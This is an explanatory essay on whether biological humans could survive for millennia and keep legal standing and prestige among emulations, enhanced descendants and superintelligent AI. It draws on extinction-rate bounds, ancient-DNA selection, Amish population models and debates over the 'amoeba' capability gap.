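# Whether unmodified humans could last for thousands of years and keep their social status among more advanced minds

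## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Writers on the far future often expect that human brains will do only a small part of the thinking. Artificial minds, software copies of people, or descendants changed beyond recognition by genetic engineering and implants may do the rest. The question is whether people with today's bodies and brains could still exist after thousands of years of such a future, and whether the newer minds would treat them as fellow citizens or give them about as much thought as a human gives an amoeba.

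An *unmodified human* here means a biological human with roughly today's genome, brain and lifespan. Such a person may use external tools and medicine, such as phones and vaccines. *Future Life Forms among Posthumans* (Cordeiro, 2003) reports the futurist Paul Wildman's view that 12 percent of Americans were already incipient cyborgs because of their pacemakers, artificial joints and lens implants. This report counts those devices as medicine and the people who have them as unmodified. *Future minds* means artificial minds, brain emulations and enhanced descendants of humans.

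Talk of "our" long future tends to hide the difference between the two groups. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that trillions of years lie ahead of us. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* replies that the problem is the word "us", because human minds and bodies can advance only so far. Intelligence could have a magnificent future that includes no unmodified humans, or a few million who live comfortably but have no say in anything.

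### Four questions in one

The question has two parts: whether unmodified humans would still exist, and whether they would keep their *social status*, which consists of *standing* and *prestige*. Standing means recognised legal and political rights, including the rights to own property and to vote. Prestige is the respect and deference that others give freely. Social status is distinct from *moral status*, which is how much a being's interests count morally, whatever its rank in society.

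People often have some of these without the others. Indian law forbids outsiders to land on North Sentinel Island, and the few people who live there have survived under that protection without taking part in the politics that produced it. The British monarch has great prestige but very little power, and opens Parliament by reading a speech that ministers wrote. Aristotle taught in Athens for years and had admirers there, but as a resident foreigner he could not vote or own land.

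Moral status can also vary independently of the rest. Children have full moral status but cannot vote. A company can own property and sue, but is not generally thought to have moral status. Before 1865, the law of the American South treated enslaved people as property. Abolition changed their standing, but their interests had mattered just as much before it. Unmodified humans might likewise keep their full moral status even if more advanced minds ignored it.

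*Artificial Persons* (2026) also distinguishes moral status from standing. Showing that an animal or an AI system is sentient normally supports the claim that people must weigh its interests, but doesn't make it their equal. People's reason for denying chimpanzees the vote is not that they think chimpanzees feel less than humans do. If that is right, future minds could care sincerely about human suffering and still leave humans without a vote, treating them roughly as decent people now treat chimpanzees.

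Standing also needs a legal order to recognise it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) raises the possibility that human law might not stay sovereign beside entities that reason and act at speeds and scales far beyond human comprehension. Rights that humans hold under their own law would then protect them only as far as the newer minds allowed. *Disempowerment* is a lasting loss of influence over how the world is run, with or without loss of life or comfort. A *singleton* is a single decision-making order at the highest level that can prevent challenges to itself. A singleton could guarantee or abolish human rights everywhere, whereas under many rival powers those rights might differ from place to place.

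### Humanity as a stage

The idea that present humanity is a stage on the way to something else has mostly gone by the name of transhumanism. In *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, not just through a few exceptional individuals. It would then be on the threshold of an existence "as different from ours as ours is from that of Pekin man", an early human whose bones were found near Beijing in the 1920s. Huxley's methods were mild by later standards. He wanted better surroundings, education and a serious exploration of human nature, with "man remaining man" throughout. Dunér, in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, describes the project as an attempt at a "religion for the future" that combined the humanist belief in a human core or potential with an evolutionary view of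 the species.

The later movement put technology at the centre. Max More's 1990 definition refers to continuing and accelerating the evolution of intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits. More, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and others then developed the Transhumanist FAQ, the first version of which dates from 1998. The FAQ, which appears on the site *What is Transhumanism?*, starts from the premise that the human species in its current form is a comparatively early phase. *The discipline and the normative deficit* (2024) describes the underlying view as a single gradient in which apes became humans, humans will become posthumans, and all of them are the same kind of thing at different stages.

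The FAQ rejects the reading of "stage" as "stage that ends". It says that people are not disposable, that the word "posthuman" doesn't imply the absence of humans, and that the aim is to give people the option of changing, not to replace them. Some people near the movement were less careful. Cordeiro recounts that the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that robots will be our rightful descendants, and that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, asked whether robots will inherit the Earth, said yes and added that they will be our children. Those remarks lean towards *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for other minds to replace humans.

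At the opposite end, Hoel's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* treats keeping humanity human as a goal in its own right. Part of the reason is that the further a civilisation departs from today's humans, the less able we are to tell whether things there are going well or badly. Someone could accept that and still think a changed future would be good for those living in it.

### The minds humans would live among

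In the FAQ, a posthuman can be a fully synthetic artificial intelligence, an enhanced upload, or a biological human after many accumulated changes. This report uses *posthuman* more narrowly, to mean a being that is descended from humans and has abilities far beyond those of any present human. The definition excludes machines built from scratch.

An *emulation*, or em, is a software copy of a particular human brain. It thinks as that person would, and its owner or operator can copy it and speed it up. The economist Robin Hanson has worked out what a society of emulations might look like. When an emulation first starts running, it is probably closer to an unmodified human than any other future mind, since it remembers a childhood and has friends who are still biological humans. But it need not stay that close, because it can run for a very long time and others can edit it.

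Enhanced descendants start from birth, parents and a body, so they would probably drift away from unmodified humans more slowly. David Pearce's essay *biointelligence explosion* expects gains from genetic enhancement to build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. The FAQ expects a continuum of modified people that overlaps with unmodified people, rather than the two hostile camps usually found in fiction. Those at the far end of the continuum could bear little resemblance to unmodified humans. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* describes posthumans with great freedom over their bodily form and with emotions adjusted to each individual's preference. Whether any unmodified humans remain alongside them depends on *holdouts*, the people or communities who refuse enhancement while others accept it.

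Artificial minds have no human ancestors and need not share any human drive, so they could be the most foreign of the three. But humans build the first of them, and today's systems learn largely from human writing, which gives them more in common with us than an alien mind would have.

Which comparison fits depends partly on how close these minds are to humans. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) collects the precedents that existing ethics offers for relations between humans and a sentient superintelligence. They include the bond between parents and children, the way humans treat animals, sentient or not, and the ethics of meeting extraterrestrials and of living beside biologically augmented humans. The paper calls all of these partial analogies. They imply quite different obligations towards humans, since people owe their parents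 much more than they owe an insect.

### Why thousands of years is a long time

The American Scholar gives the age of *Homo sapiens* as about 200,000 years and the length of recorded history as about 5,000. Another 5,000 years would be 200 generations of 25 years each, and any arrangement that protects unmodified humans for that long has to survive the handover from each generation to the next.

Few people have tried to forecast on this scale. Cordeiro describes one attempt, in which the Millennium Project sent a two-round questionnaire to a chosen panel, asking how factors such as a global ethical system or the ability to destroy humanity might develop over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. This produced six scenarios for the year 3000, with titles like "Still Alive at 3000" and "The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire". Such scenarios widen the range of possibilities people consider, without showing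 how likely each one is.

For some future minds the same stretch of calendar would be much longer. The conversion is a multiplication:

experienced time = speed-up × calendar time

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain has 1,000 times as many thoughts in an hour, and the outside world seems 1,000 times slower to it. Over 1,000 calendar years, it gets a million years of experience.

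| Calendar time | Experienced at 1,000 times brain speed | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 83 minutes | a human speaks one sentence |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | most of a university degree |
| 5 years | 5,000 years | all of recorded history |
| 200 years | 200,000 years | the age of *Homo sapiens* |
| 1,000 years | 1,000,000 years | five times the age of *Homo sapiens* |

The factor of 1,000 is an illustration. At ten times brain speed, the last row would show 10,000 years. The figures also assume that the mind runs without a break. In a calendar millennium, a thousand copies running at 1,000 times brain speed would together accumulate a billion years of experience, though each would live through no more than a million.

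This matters for promises. Suppose fast minds agree to leave the Earth's farmland to humans for a century. That is about four human generations, but the fast minds would experience it as 100,000 years, during which they could reconsider the deal, forget why anyone made it, or turn into a different sort of mind. It is hard to think of a human institution that offers guidance on commitments of that length.

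A mind can think faster than a human without being smarter in kind. The FAQ uses "weak superintelligence" for a human-like intellect running fast and "strong superintelligence" for one that is also smarter in kind. It adds that a dog's brain would not become a human intellect however much it was sped up. A million years of experience may produce great knowledge and skill without producing thoughts that a human could never follow. Faster thinking also doesn't by itself speed up outside processes such as crop growth or court hearings.

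### The amoeba comparison as an argument

The *amoeba comparison* is the claim that future minds will be to unmodified humans what humans are to amoebas, or to ants, worms or beetles. Huxley mentioned microscopic single-celled animals to show how far life had already come, but he compared the step ahead to the one from Pekin man, a much nearer relative, to modern humans.

Later writers mostly use insects for the comparison. Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, ask which creature is 1,000 times less intelligent than an average human and suggest a lizard, or perhaps an insect, though they add that trying to quantify intelligence is highly misleading. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, uses ants to argue that humans would struggle even to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians mailing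 list where many transhumanist ideas first circulated, discussed the insect analogy because others used it to argue that posthumans must be incomprehensible to us.

All of these concern understanding or ability. To get from there to rank takes another step, which becomes visible when one sets the argument out:

1. The gap in capability between future minds and unmodified humans will be vast, comparable to the gap between humans and amoebas.
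2. Social status follows capability: beings that fall vastly short of those around them in capability get neither standing nor prestige from them.
3. So unmodified humans will have no social status among future minds.

The conclusion follows if both premises hold. Premise 1 is a forecast that could be true of some future minds and false of others, most obviously a newly made emulation.

Premise 2 is harder to pin down, because "follows" can mean several things. It might be a claim about power, that the strong take what they want and the weak cannot enforce their rights. The usual evidence is human dominance over other animals, but Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, while humans will control many aspects of how they build new intelligent agents. The FAQ adds that human laws already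 protect people of very unequal capacities, and that the tallest 90 percent of the population could in principle enslave the shortest tenth but do not. That shows status need not track ability within one species, but differences among humans are tiny compared with the gap in premise 1, so the example is weak evidence.

Premise 2 might instead be about desert. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) describes hierarchical accounts of moral status, on which beings with greater cognitive or emotional capacities may have higher moral value, and warns that superior minds could then have a legitimate claim to scarce resources at humanity's expense. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that *super-beneficiaries*, beings that gain far more welfare than humans do from the same resources, might also have stronger moral claims to those resources. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems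 of Debatable Personhood* (2023) considers the opposing possibility that moral status has a final threshold, which humans have already crossed, and that all beings beyond it are peers. If so, even an enormous gap in capacities would leave human moral status unchanged.

Premise 2 can also be read as a claim about admiration, that minds respect ability and lose interest in those who lack it. The three readings need different evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the others. For example, a human might lose every contest of power with future minds and still be their moral equal, or have secure legal rights but be of no interest to anyone.

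Even if the whole argument is sound, it shows less than the word "amoeba" implies, because its conclusion is about status and leaves survival open. Amoebas still exist, and Finney observed that lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived in close association with humans, using a very crude model of what humans do. These animals have survived without any political rights. Humans would find it harder to live that way, since they need far more food and room than a flea, take about twenty years to grow up, and have children only if they want to.

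## Could unmodified humans survive for thousands of years?

A population of unmodified humans lasts only as long as enough people keep having unmodified children. Even if every future mind were friendly, the population could end in three ways. A natural disaster could kill everyone. Evolution could slowly change people until they were no longer human in today's sense. Or people could choose to become something else, until no unmodified humans remain. If more advanced minds were not friendly, they might also kill humans or let them die.

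### Extinction by natural causes

Nobody can estimate the extinction rate of *Homo sapiens* from past cases, because there are none. Adding up the known hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, would leave out undiscovered ones. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoided both problems by relying only on the fact that humans have already lasted at least 200,000 years.

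They assumed a constant rate of extinction, μ, per year. That gives

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

Humans would be unlikely to have survived this long if their annual risk of extinction were high. At a risk of 1 in 14,000 per year, a species would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, it would have a one-in-ten chance. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old, lowers the second figure to 1 in 870,000. The same calculation gives the chance of surviving the next 5,000 years at each rate.

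| Annual chance of natural extinction | Chance of having lasted 200,000 years at that rate | Chance of lasting another 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | about 1 in a million | 70% |
| 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 10 | 94% |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 99.4% |

Since the rates are upper limits, the percentages in the last column are lower limits. The 70 percent in particular is not a forecast, because believing it would mean believing that humans have already had a million-to-one stroke of luck.

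Our long record of survival could reflect a selection effect. If a species needs a long time to develop science, any species that survives to date its own fossils will find a long record, however dangerous the world is. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with four models of how long it takes observers to arise. The bias is small when observers can arise early by chance, because in a very dangerous world the few lineages that reached science would mostly have reached it fast and would have a short record behind them. In the simplest model, the bias never changes the bounds by more than a factor of two.

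The bias becomes severe only if science always takes a nearly fixed time, about 200,000 years, to emerge. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Their bounds also fit the fossil record of other species, where, for example, the median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years. Supervolcanoes are harder to reconcile with the bounds, since by one estimate eruptions above the usual size threshold occur every 17,000 years. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years occurred 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

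### Gott's estimate and the objection to it

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott took the same 200,000 years and drew a forecast from it. Gott (1993) assumed that we do not live at a special time in human history. In that case there is a 95 percent chance that we are in the middle 95 percent of it, outside the first fortieth and the last fortieth. If exactly one fortieth has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and if one fortieth remains, the future is a thirty-ninth of the past. In PBS's *J. Richard Gott III* he does the sums: humanity should last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. The general rule is

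chance that the future is at least Y times the past = 1 / (1 + Y)

For another 5,000 years Y is 0.025, so the rule gives a chance of about 97.6 percent.

The main objection is that the argument stops working once you know how old the thing is. Caves (2000), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that if you come across something in progress without knowing when it began, you might be anywhere in its lifetime. But once you learn its age, the correct procedure is to start from what you already believed about how long such things last and rule out the durations it has exceeded. Gott's rule leaves out those prior beliefs. Applied to a woman on her 50th birthday, it gives her a one-in-three chance of living past 150. Caves finds that the rule makes sense as a predictor only for things with no identifiable time scale, and a human life has one. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on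 each of six elderly dogs that it would not live to twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour.

In *Space Longevity*, Gott also reports testing his formula on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his paper came out, with a success rate of 94.55 percent. This does not fully answer Caves, because a tally of hundreds of leaders at one moment tests the version of the rule that Caves accepts, in which nobody uses the age of any particular case. The result gives no reason to trust the rule for one leader who has already ruled for 40 years, or for one species known to be 200,000 years old.

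### Risks that humans create

Neither calculation covers dangers that people create. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues excluded them deliberately because a record of survival is evidence only about hazards that were present during that record. Humans have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, or 0.04 percent of the 200,000-year record. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that, at those odds, if one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their highest ceiling. They also name biotechnology and artificial general intelligence as possible future dangers.

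Gott's rule ignores causes altogether, but its answer still depends on when one starts the clock. If one counts from 1945 and asks how long humanity's time with nuclear weapons will last, the rule gives between 2 and about 3,200 more years, and only a 1.6 percent chance of more than 5,000. This is not an extinction forecast, since that period could end in disarmament. But it shows that the same rule, applied to a clock that people might reasonably pick, gives a very different impression of how settled the future is.

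*Extinction of the human species* points out that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Many terrible events would fall short of that, which is some reason for hope. Still, the 94 percent figure mainly shows that nature is a small part of the problem.

### How much people have changed in 10,000 years

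If humans last, they will also evolve, and ancient DNA has made it possible to measure how fast. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) compared the genomes of 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East with those of 6,438 people living today. They looked for gene variants that had steadily become more or less common, by more than migration and chance could explain. They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of natural selection above 99 percent.

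| Effect of the variant today | Change in frequency | When |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the risk of coeliac disease | about 0% to 20% | last 4,000 years |
| Gives blood group B | about 0% to 10% | last 6,000 years |
| Predicts straight hair and male baldness | about 50% to 20% | last 7,000 years |
| Resists HIV, in people with two copies | about 2% to 8% | 6,000 to 2,000 years ago |
| Raises the risk of tuberculosis, in people with two copies | about 0% to 9%, then down to 3% | rise from 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, fall since |

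The best-known case is lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) describes it as the most strongly selected single-gene trait of the past 10,000 years in many populations. Even so, it spread slowly. According to the University of Exeter, the trait first shows up around 4,700–4,600 BC and was not common until about 1,000 BC. In central Europe, its spread was more or less over by the Middle Ages. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele (T-13910)* gives a frequency of 72 percent in medieval Germany, compared with 71–80 percent in Germany and Austria now. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found strong selection on the European variant until about 100 generations ago and much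 less since. Only about a third of the world's adults have the trait today, and those without it are not considered a different kind of human.

Traits that depend on thousands of genes have also shifted. Geneticists measure this with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many variants on a trait. Akbari and colleagues found that over ten millennia the average score for body fat fell by 1.04 standard deviations and the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74. An average person from 10,000 years ago would have a polygenic score for test performance at roughly the 23rd percentile today. That doesn't mean such people were less able, because the scores come from modern industrial societies, most of the selection took place before there were schools, and in Iceland the trend in the score for years of schooling reversed during the last century. Brains may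 also have shrunk. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* reports that average brain size fell by about 10 percent, or one standard deviation, over the same period.

None of this takes people outside the "current form". Nearly all of it is variants becoming more or less common, so someone from 8000 BC would fall well within the range of people alive now. Colbran and colleagues studied five regions of the world and found that a new variant rarely replaces an old one completely. They also found that selection has held women's waist-to-hip ratio steady across populations. Another 5,000 years at this pace would probably produce people we would recognise without hesitation, though a million years might not.

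### Embryo selection and gene editing

Technology could move the same scores much faster. Suppose parents create ten embryos by IVF, compute a polygenic score for each, and implant the highest. On average, the best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and scores vary only about 0.71 times as widely among full siblings as in the whole population. So

gain in one generation = 1.54 × 0.71 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations of the score

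If everyone did this once, the average score would change about as much as natural selection changed the body fat score in 10,000 years. The trait itself would change less, because the scores predict only part of it, but that was also true of the ancient changes.

Gene editing can add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable CCR5, the gene behind the HIV resistance in the table. Natural selection took about 4,000 years to raise the frequency of the resistance variant from 2 to 8 percent.

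It is unclear at what point people stop being unmodified. A selected embryo is one that its parents might have had anyway, so the child has an ordinary human genome. But if a population selected embryos for ten generations in a row, and enough genetic variation remained, its average score on the selected trait could end up some ten standard deviations from ours, beyond anyone now alive. The most natural limit for "unmodified" is the range of people living today. A community that forbids brain implants but allows embryo screening as ordinary medicine could then pass that limit without anyone deciding to. To stay unmodified for thousands of years, people would have to refuse some technologies that look harmless at the time, or at least limit how often they use them.

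### Holdouts and the Amish

Writing in The Conversation, Anders Sandberg expects some unmodified humans to survive for thousands of years. He thinks humanity will most likely split into many species in the long run. Even if enhancement became as cheap and common as mobile phones, some people would refuse it on principle and build their self-image around being "normal". Over the generations, the most enhanced people would become one or more posthuman species, and those who refused would be another, calling themselves the "real humans". In his picture of the year one million, some people still look more or less like us, though fewer than now.

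Sandberg's model for how unmodified humans might live is the Amish, whose way of life the surrounding United States both makes possible and protects. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court exempted Amish children from compulsory schooling after eighth grade. Sandberg argues that human rights and legal protections could do something similar for normal humans among software minds. Leaving aside the obvious present dangers, he thinks that if biological humans go extinct, the most likely reason will be a lack of respect, tolerance and binding contracts between them and posthuman species.

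The Amish turn down much of what their neighbours have, and their population is growing quickly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish were living in North America in June 2026, up from about 318,390 in 2017, and says that the population doubles about every 20 years. The increase over the latest year was 2.5 percent, which implies doubling in about 28 years, though one year of estimates is weak evidence. Almost all of the growth comes from within. Penn State researcher Cory Anderson reports an average of 6.1 children per woman and says that about 85 percent of people born Amish remain Amish. He found only 154 people who had joined from outside in 70 or 80 years.

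The fertility figure looks solid, since *Amish fertility in the United States* (Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, 2025) found just over six children in two independent sources, a national survey and the printed directories that Amish communities compile. It is less clear whether fertility will stay that high. Stone and colleagues saw hints that less strict Amish groups are starting to limit births, and *Population Growth and Fertility Patterns in an Old Order Amish Settlement* describes falling fertility in one settlement between 1924 and 2014, although that settlement was still growing by 3 percent a year.

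I think the comparison has a bigger weakness than the numbers, which is that the Amish give up much less than future holdouts might have to. Anderson puts Amish life expectancy at 81.2 years, slightly above the American average. A holdout's neighbours might live for many centuries, or think a thousand times faster. Parents might accept a life without cars for their children more readily than a life that ends at 80 when it needn't. The Amish have also been in America for only about 300 years, or a dozen generations or so.

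### A model of staying and leaving

A simple model shows how much depends on the two numbers. Each generation is the last one multiplied by a factor:

multiplier = (children per woman / 2) × share who stay

The model divides by two because each couple needs two children to replace itself. It assumes equal numbers of men and women and that all children grow up. For the Amish, the multiplier is 6.1 / 2 × 0.85, or about 2.6. The results below start with 8 billion unmodified humans and cover 100 generations of 25 years each, or 2,500 years.

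| Children per woman | Share who stay | Multiplier | Unmodified humans after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100% | 0.75 | none |
| 2 | 85% | 0.85 | about 700 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.95 | about 47 million |
| 2 | 99% | 0.99 | about 2.9 billion |
| 6 | 85% | 2.55 | growth until resources run short |

With two children per couple, a retention rate higher than churches typically achieve still leaves about 700 people, and the last of them would be gone about 40 generations later. The first row is perhaps more worrying. Anderson gives 1.5 children as the current American average, and at that rate the population disappears in about 80 generations even if nobody leaves.

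With six children per woman, the population would instead grow too large. Even today's 421,200 Amish would pass 8 billion in 11 generations, and starting from 8 billion, the formula gives more people after 100 generations than the Earth has atoms. Something would stop the growth long before then, such as a law or a shortage of land or food. Competition with other kinds of mind for the same resources could stop it sooner. To hold steady with 85 percent staying, a population needs about 2.35 children per woman. Humans have had much higher birth rates before, but people would have to want that many children.

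### What the model leaves out

The multiplier is assumed to be constant, but it would surely change over 100 generations. Religious communities that look stable can shrink. An 1876 note called *Depopulation* claimed that the number of Quakers in Britain and Ireland had fallen from about 70,000 in 1690 to no more than 26,000, while the general population tripled. It reported only 2,400 more deaths than births among British Quakers since 1810, so if the figures are anywhere near right, much of the decline probably came from people leaving.

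Selection for staying works in the other direction. If the wish to remain unmodified passes from parents to children, through genes or upbringing, each generation that remains will be more inclined to stay than the last. Suppose 99 percent of children stay unmodified in 10 percent of families, and about 83 percent do in the rest. The average is still 85 percent at the start. With two children per family, though, about 290 million people remain after 100 generations, compared with 700 if every family had the 85 percent rate. Nearly all of them descend from the 10 percent of families most inclined to stay.

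That assumes perfect inheritance, which is unrealistic. For family size, a related trait, *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites correlations of only 0.09 and 0.07 between the fertility of nineteenth-century Amish couples and the size of the families that the wives and husbands came from. Large families have persisted among the Amish anyway, probably because the whole community expects them. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* says that the norms of Old Order Anabaptists, the wider group that includes the Amish, effectively block reproductive change. So a holdout population may depend less on individual families holding out than on communities staying strict, and a whole community can change its norms at once.

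The model also has no way back in. If a fixed number of people join or return in each generation, a shrinking population levels off at

steady population = arrivals per generation / (1 − multiplier)

With a multiplier of 0.85 and a million arrivals per generation, the population settles at about 6.7 million. With about 50 arrivals per generation, the rate at which outsiders have joined the Amish, it settles at around 340. How many modified people could become unmodified again depends on how they were modified. Someone with a brain implant might have it removed, and the children of people who changed only their own bodies would be born unmodified. An emulation has no body to go back to, and edited genes pass to the next generation unless someone edits them back.

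Finally, even if the number of unmodified humans fell to zero, their absence might not be permanent. A human genome is about three billion letters long and takes little storage. Future minds that kept a large collection of genomes, and had artificial wombs or willing surrogate mothers, could produce unmodified humans after a gap of centuries. They could also use the collection to add genetic diversity to a community of 700, which is close to the size at which conservation biologists begin to worry about inbreeding. Whether bringing humans back counts as survival depends on what one wanted to survive. The human body and brain would exist again, but the first children would have no human parents to raise them and no living human culture to join, and they would exist only because whoever kept the genomes wanted them to.

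## How far the amoeba comparison holds

If unmodified humans last for thousands of years, the minds around them will have had that long to become more capable. The amoeba comparison is a guess about how much more capable than humans they will be, and the argument that humans will have no social status starts from that guess. Whether such a wide gap is possible depends largely on what made humans more capable than other animals, and on whether something similar could happen again.

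### Versions of the comparison

The comparison has no obvious originator and comes in several forms, most often with insects in place of amoebas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom warned against picturing a superintelligent AI as a scientific genius beside an average person, and suggested that an average person beside a beetle or a worm might be closer. Like the writers who used insects, he was comparing abilities, not rank.

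Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes imaginary conversations in which bacteria talk. *The Large and Small Powers of Ten*, Jolly's review of the book, lists Sigmund Freud, Ned Ludd, Futurist Bacteria, and Friend of Futurist Bacteria among the speakers. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology until no clear line separates the two, so most people in his future have joined the newer minds and do not live beneath them.

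In *What is Intelligence?* (2025), the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas draws a more hopeful comparison with microbes. He thinks human cognition will take on a new role, much as some ancient microbes found new niches and others became partners inside larger cells.

Some versions of the comparison involve no other species. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, describes superintelligence as being to John von Neumann what von Neumann was to an average person. Von Neumann was one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, but he and an average person could have had lunch together, disagreed about politics and voted in the same election, none of which a worm can do. The choice of example therefore implies a good deal about the status humans would keep, before anyone has given an argument.

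### The case for a vast gap

Humans are unlikely to be the most intelligent beings that could exist. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* points out that no natural law requires humans to be as intelligent as they could be. Bostrom, quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*, calls us probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Humans filled that niche because they got there first. Aaronson adds that the human brain was limited by having to fit through the birth canal, move around with its owner and run on very little energy. Humans also didn't need algebraic number theory to survive on the savannah.

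The range of intelligence among animals is further evidence. Humans have put people on the Moon, and chimpanzees, whose brains have much the same structure, have not. If evolution could produce a difference that large, perhaps engineering could produce another. But humans are at the top of this range, so it shows that large differences are possible without showing how much more intelligent than us a mind could be.

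Artificial minds also have some advantages that don't depend on any new kind of thought. Kurzweil estimates in *The Singularity* that signalling is about ten million times slower in the brain than in electronics, though the brain makes up for much of this by doing many things at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, mention our very limited working memory, our slow reading and arithmetic, and how quickly we lose skills and facts we have learned.

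Copying may matter more than either. A reader commenting on the online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* points out that it is notoriously hard to train a student to the level of an unusually accomplished teacher, whereas a digital mind could copy itself. If an expert needs 30 years of training, a thousand human experts need 30,000 person-years in total, but a thousand digital ones need 30 years and some storage. The same reader expects artificial minds to merge far more easily than humans could, which would pass on knowledge without the misunderstandings that come with language. That is more speculative, because a mind that can be copied can't necessarily be merged with another.

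Another reader gave an example of what humans miss. In 2000, a paper in *Nature* explained the advantages of a simple component for neural networks, now known as ReLU. The reader said that AI researchers ignored it for most of a decade, rediscovered it between 2009 and 2011, and were using it almost everywhere by 2015. A mind that could keep track of the whole literature might have spared them the delay. The essay's author replied that any mind with finite computing power has to skim most of what it reads, so even a very advanced one would miss things that look obvious afterwards.

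### More thinking and better thinking

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: minds that are only faster, minds that are smarter in kind, and collectives of many smaller minds working together. The amoeba comparison requires minds that are smarter in kind, but fast thinking and copying lead most directly to the other two forms.

That limits the gap less than it might seem, because any one of the three could eventually produce the others, according to the summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 5*. A million researchers who thought faster than humans, but no better, would have a very long time to work out how to build something better than themselves. It would be surprising if they made no progress over thousands of calendar years, unless nothing much better is possible.

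Computing power is a poor measure of how much better such a mind would be. Jolly quotes Kurzweil's prediction that, by the mid-2040s, the intelligence created each year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The calculation behind the prediction counts computations per second. Now take a problem that requires planning ahead, with a fixed number of choices at each step. Checking every possible plan takes

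number of plans = choices per step ^ number of steps

A billion times more computing lets a planner look nine steps further ahead if each step has ten choices, or about 30 steps further if each has two. That is useful, but it seems like a smaller advantage than a person has over a worm.

Better methods can do more than extra computing power. Jolly describes how the chess program Deep Fritz used stored patterns and needed far less computing power than Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov by searching large trees of moves. It therefore matters how close human brains are to the best possible methods, and *How Smart Are Humans?* treats this as an open question. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is right, some problems get exponentially harder as they grow, whatever method is used. Future minds would gain mostly from more hardware if human brains already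 come fairly close to the best available trade-offs, but the gap between those minds and humans could be enormous if human brains are far from them.

### Did language cross a threshold?

*How Smart Are Humans?* also offers a reason to expect a smaller gap. Perhaps humans have an inborn ability to use complex language that all other species lack, and are otherwise only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say 1.5 times (though it isn't clear what that multiple would measure). Language lets people exchange complicated ideas and build on what earlier generations knew, which could account for most of what humans have achieved. A species can make that jump only once, so artificial minds would be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods".

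Research on animals gives this some support. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) name four things besides language that great human achievements require: invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness. They conclude that many animals have all four. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects. Chimpanzees shape tools for collecting ants and termites, sometimes finishing them before use, which suggests they have the right form in mind. Complex language is the exception, and written language in particular has let humans build worldwide communities in which people rely on one another's knowledge.

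The best-known child who grew up without language is Genie, whose family kept her in isolation for her first 13 years. At 14, she had an estimated mental age of between five and eight. Nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language, because she had also suffered severe abuse and had almost nothing to occupy her mind.

If language explains most of the human lead over chimpanzees, then one added ability was enough to take a primate from fishing for termites with sticks to space travel. If another ability of that kind exists, minds that acquired it could leave humans as far behind as humans left chimpanzees.

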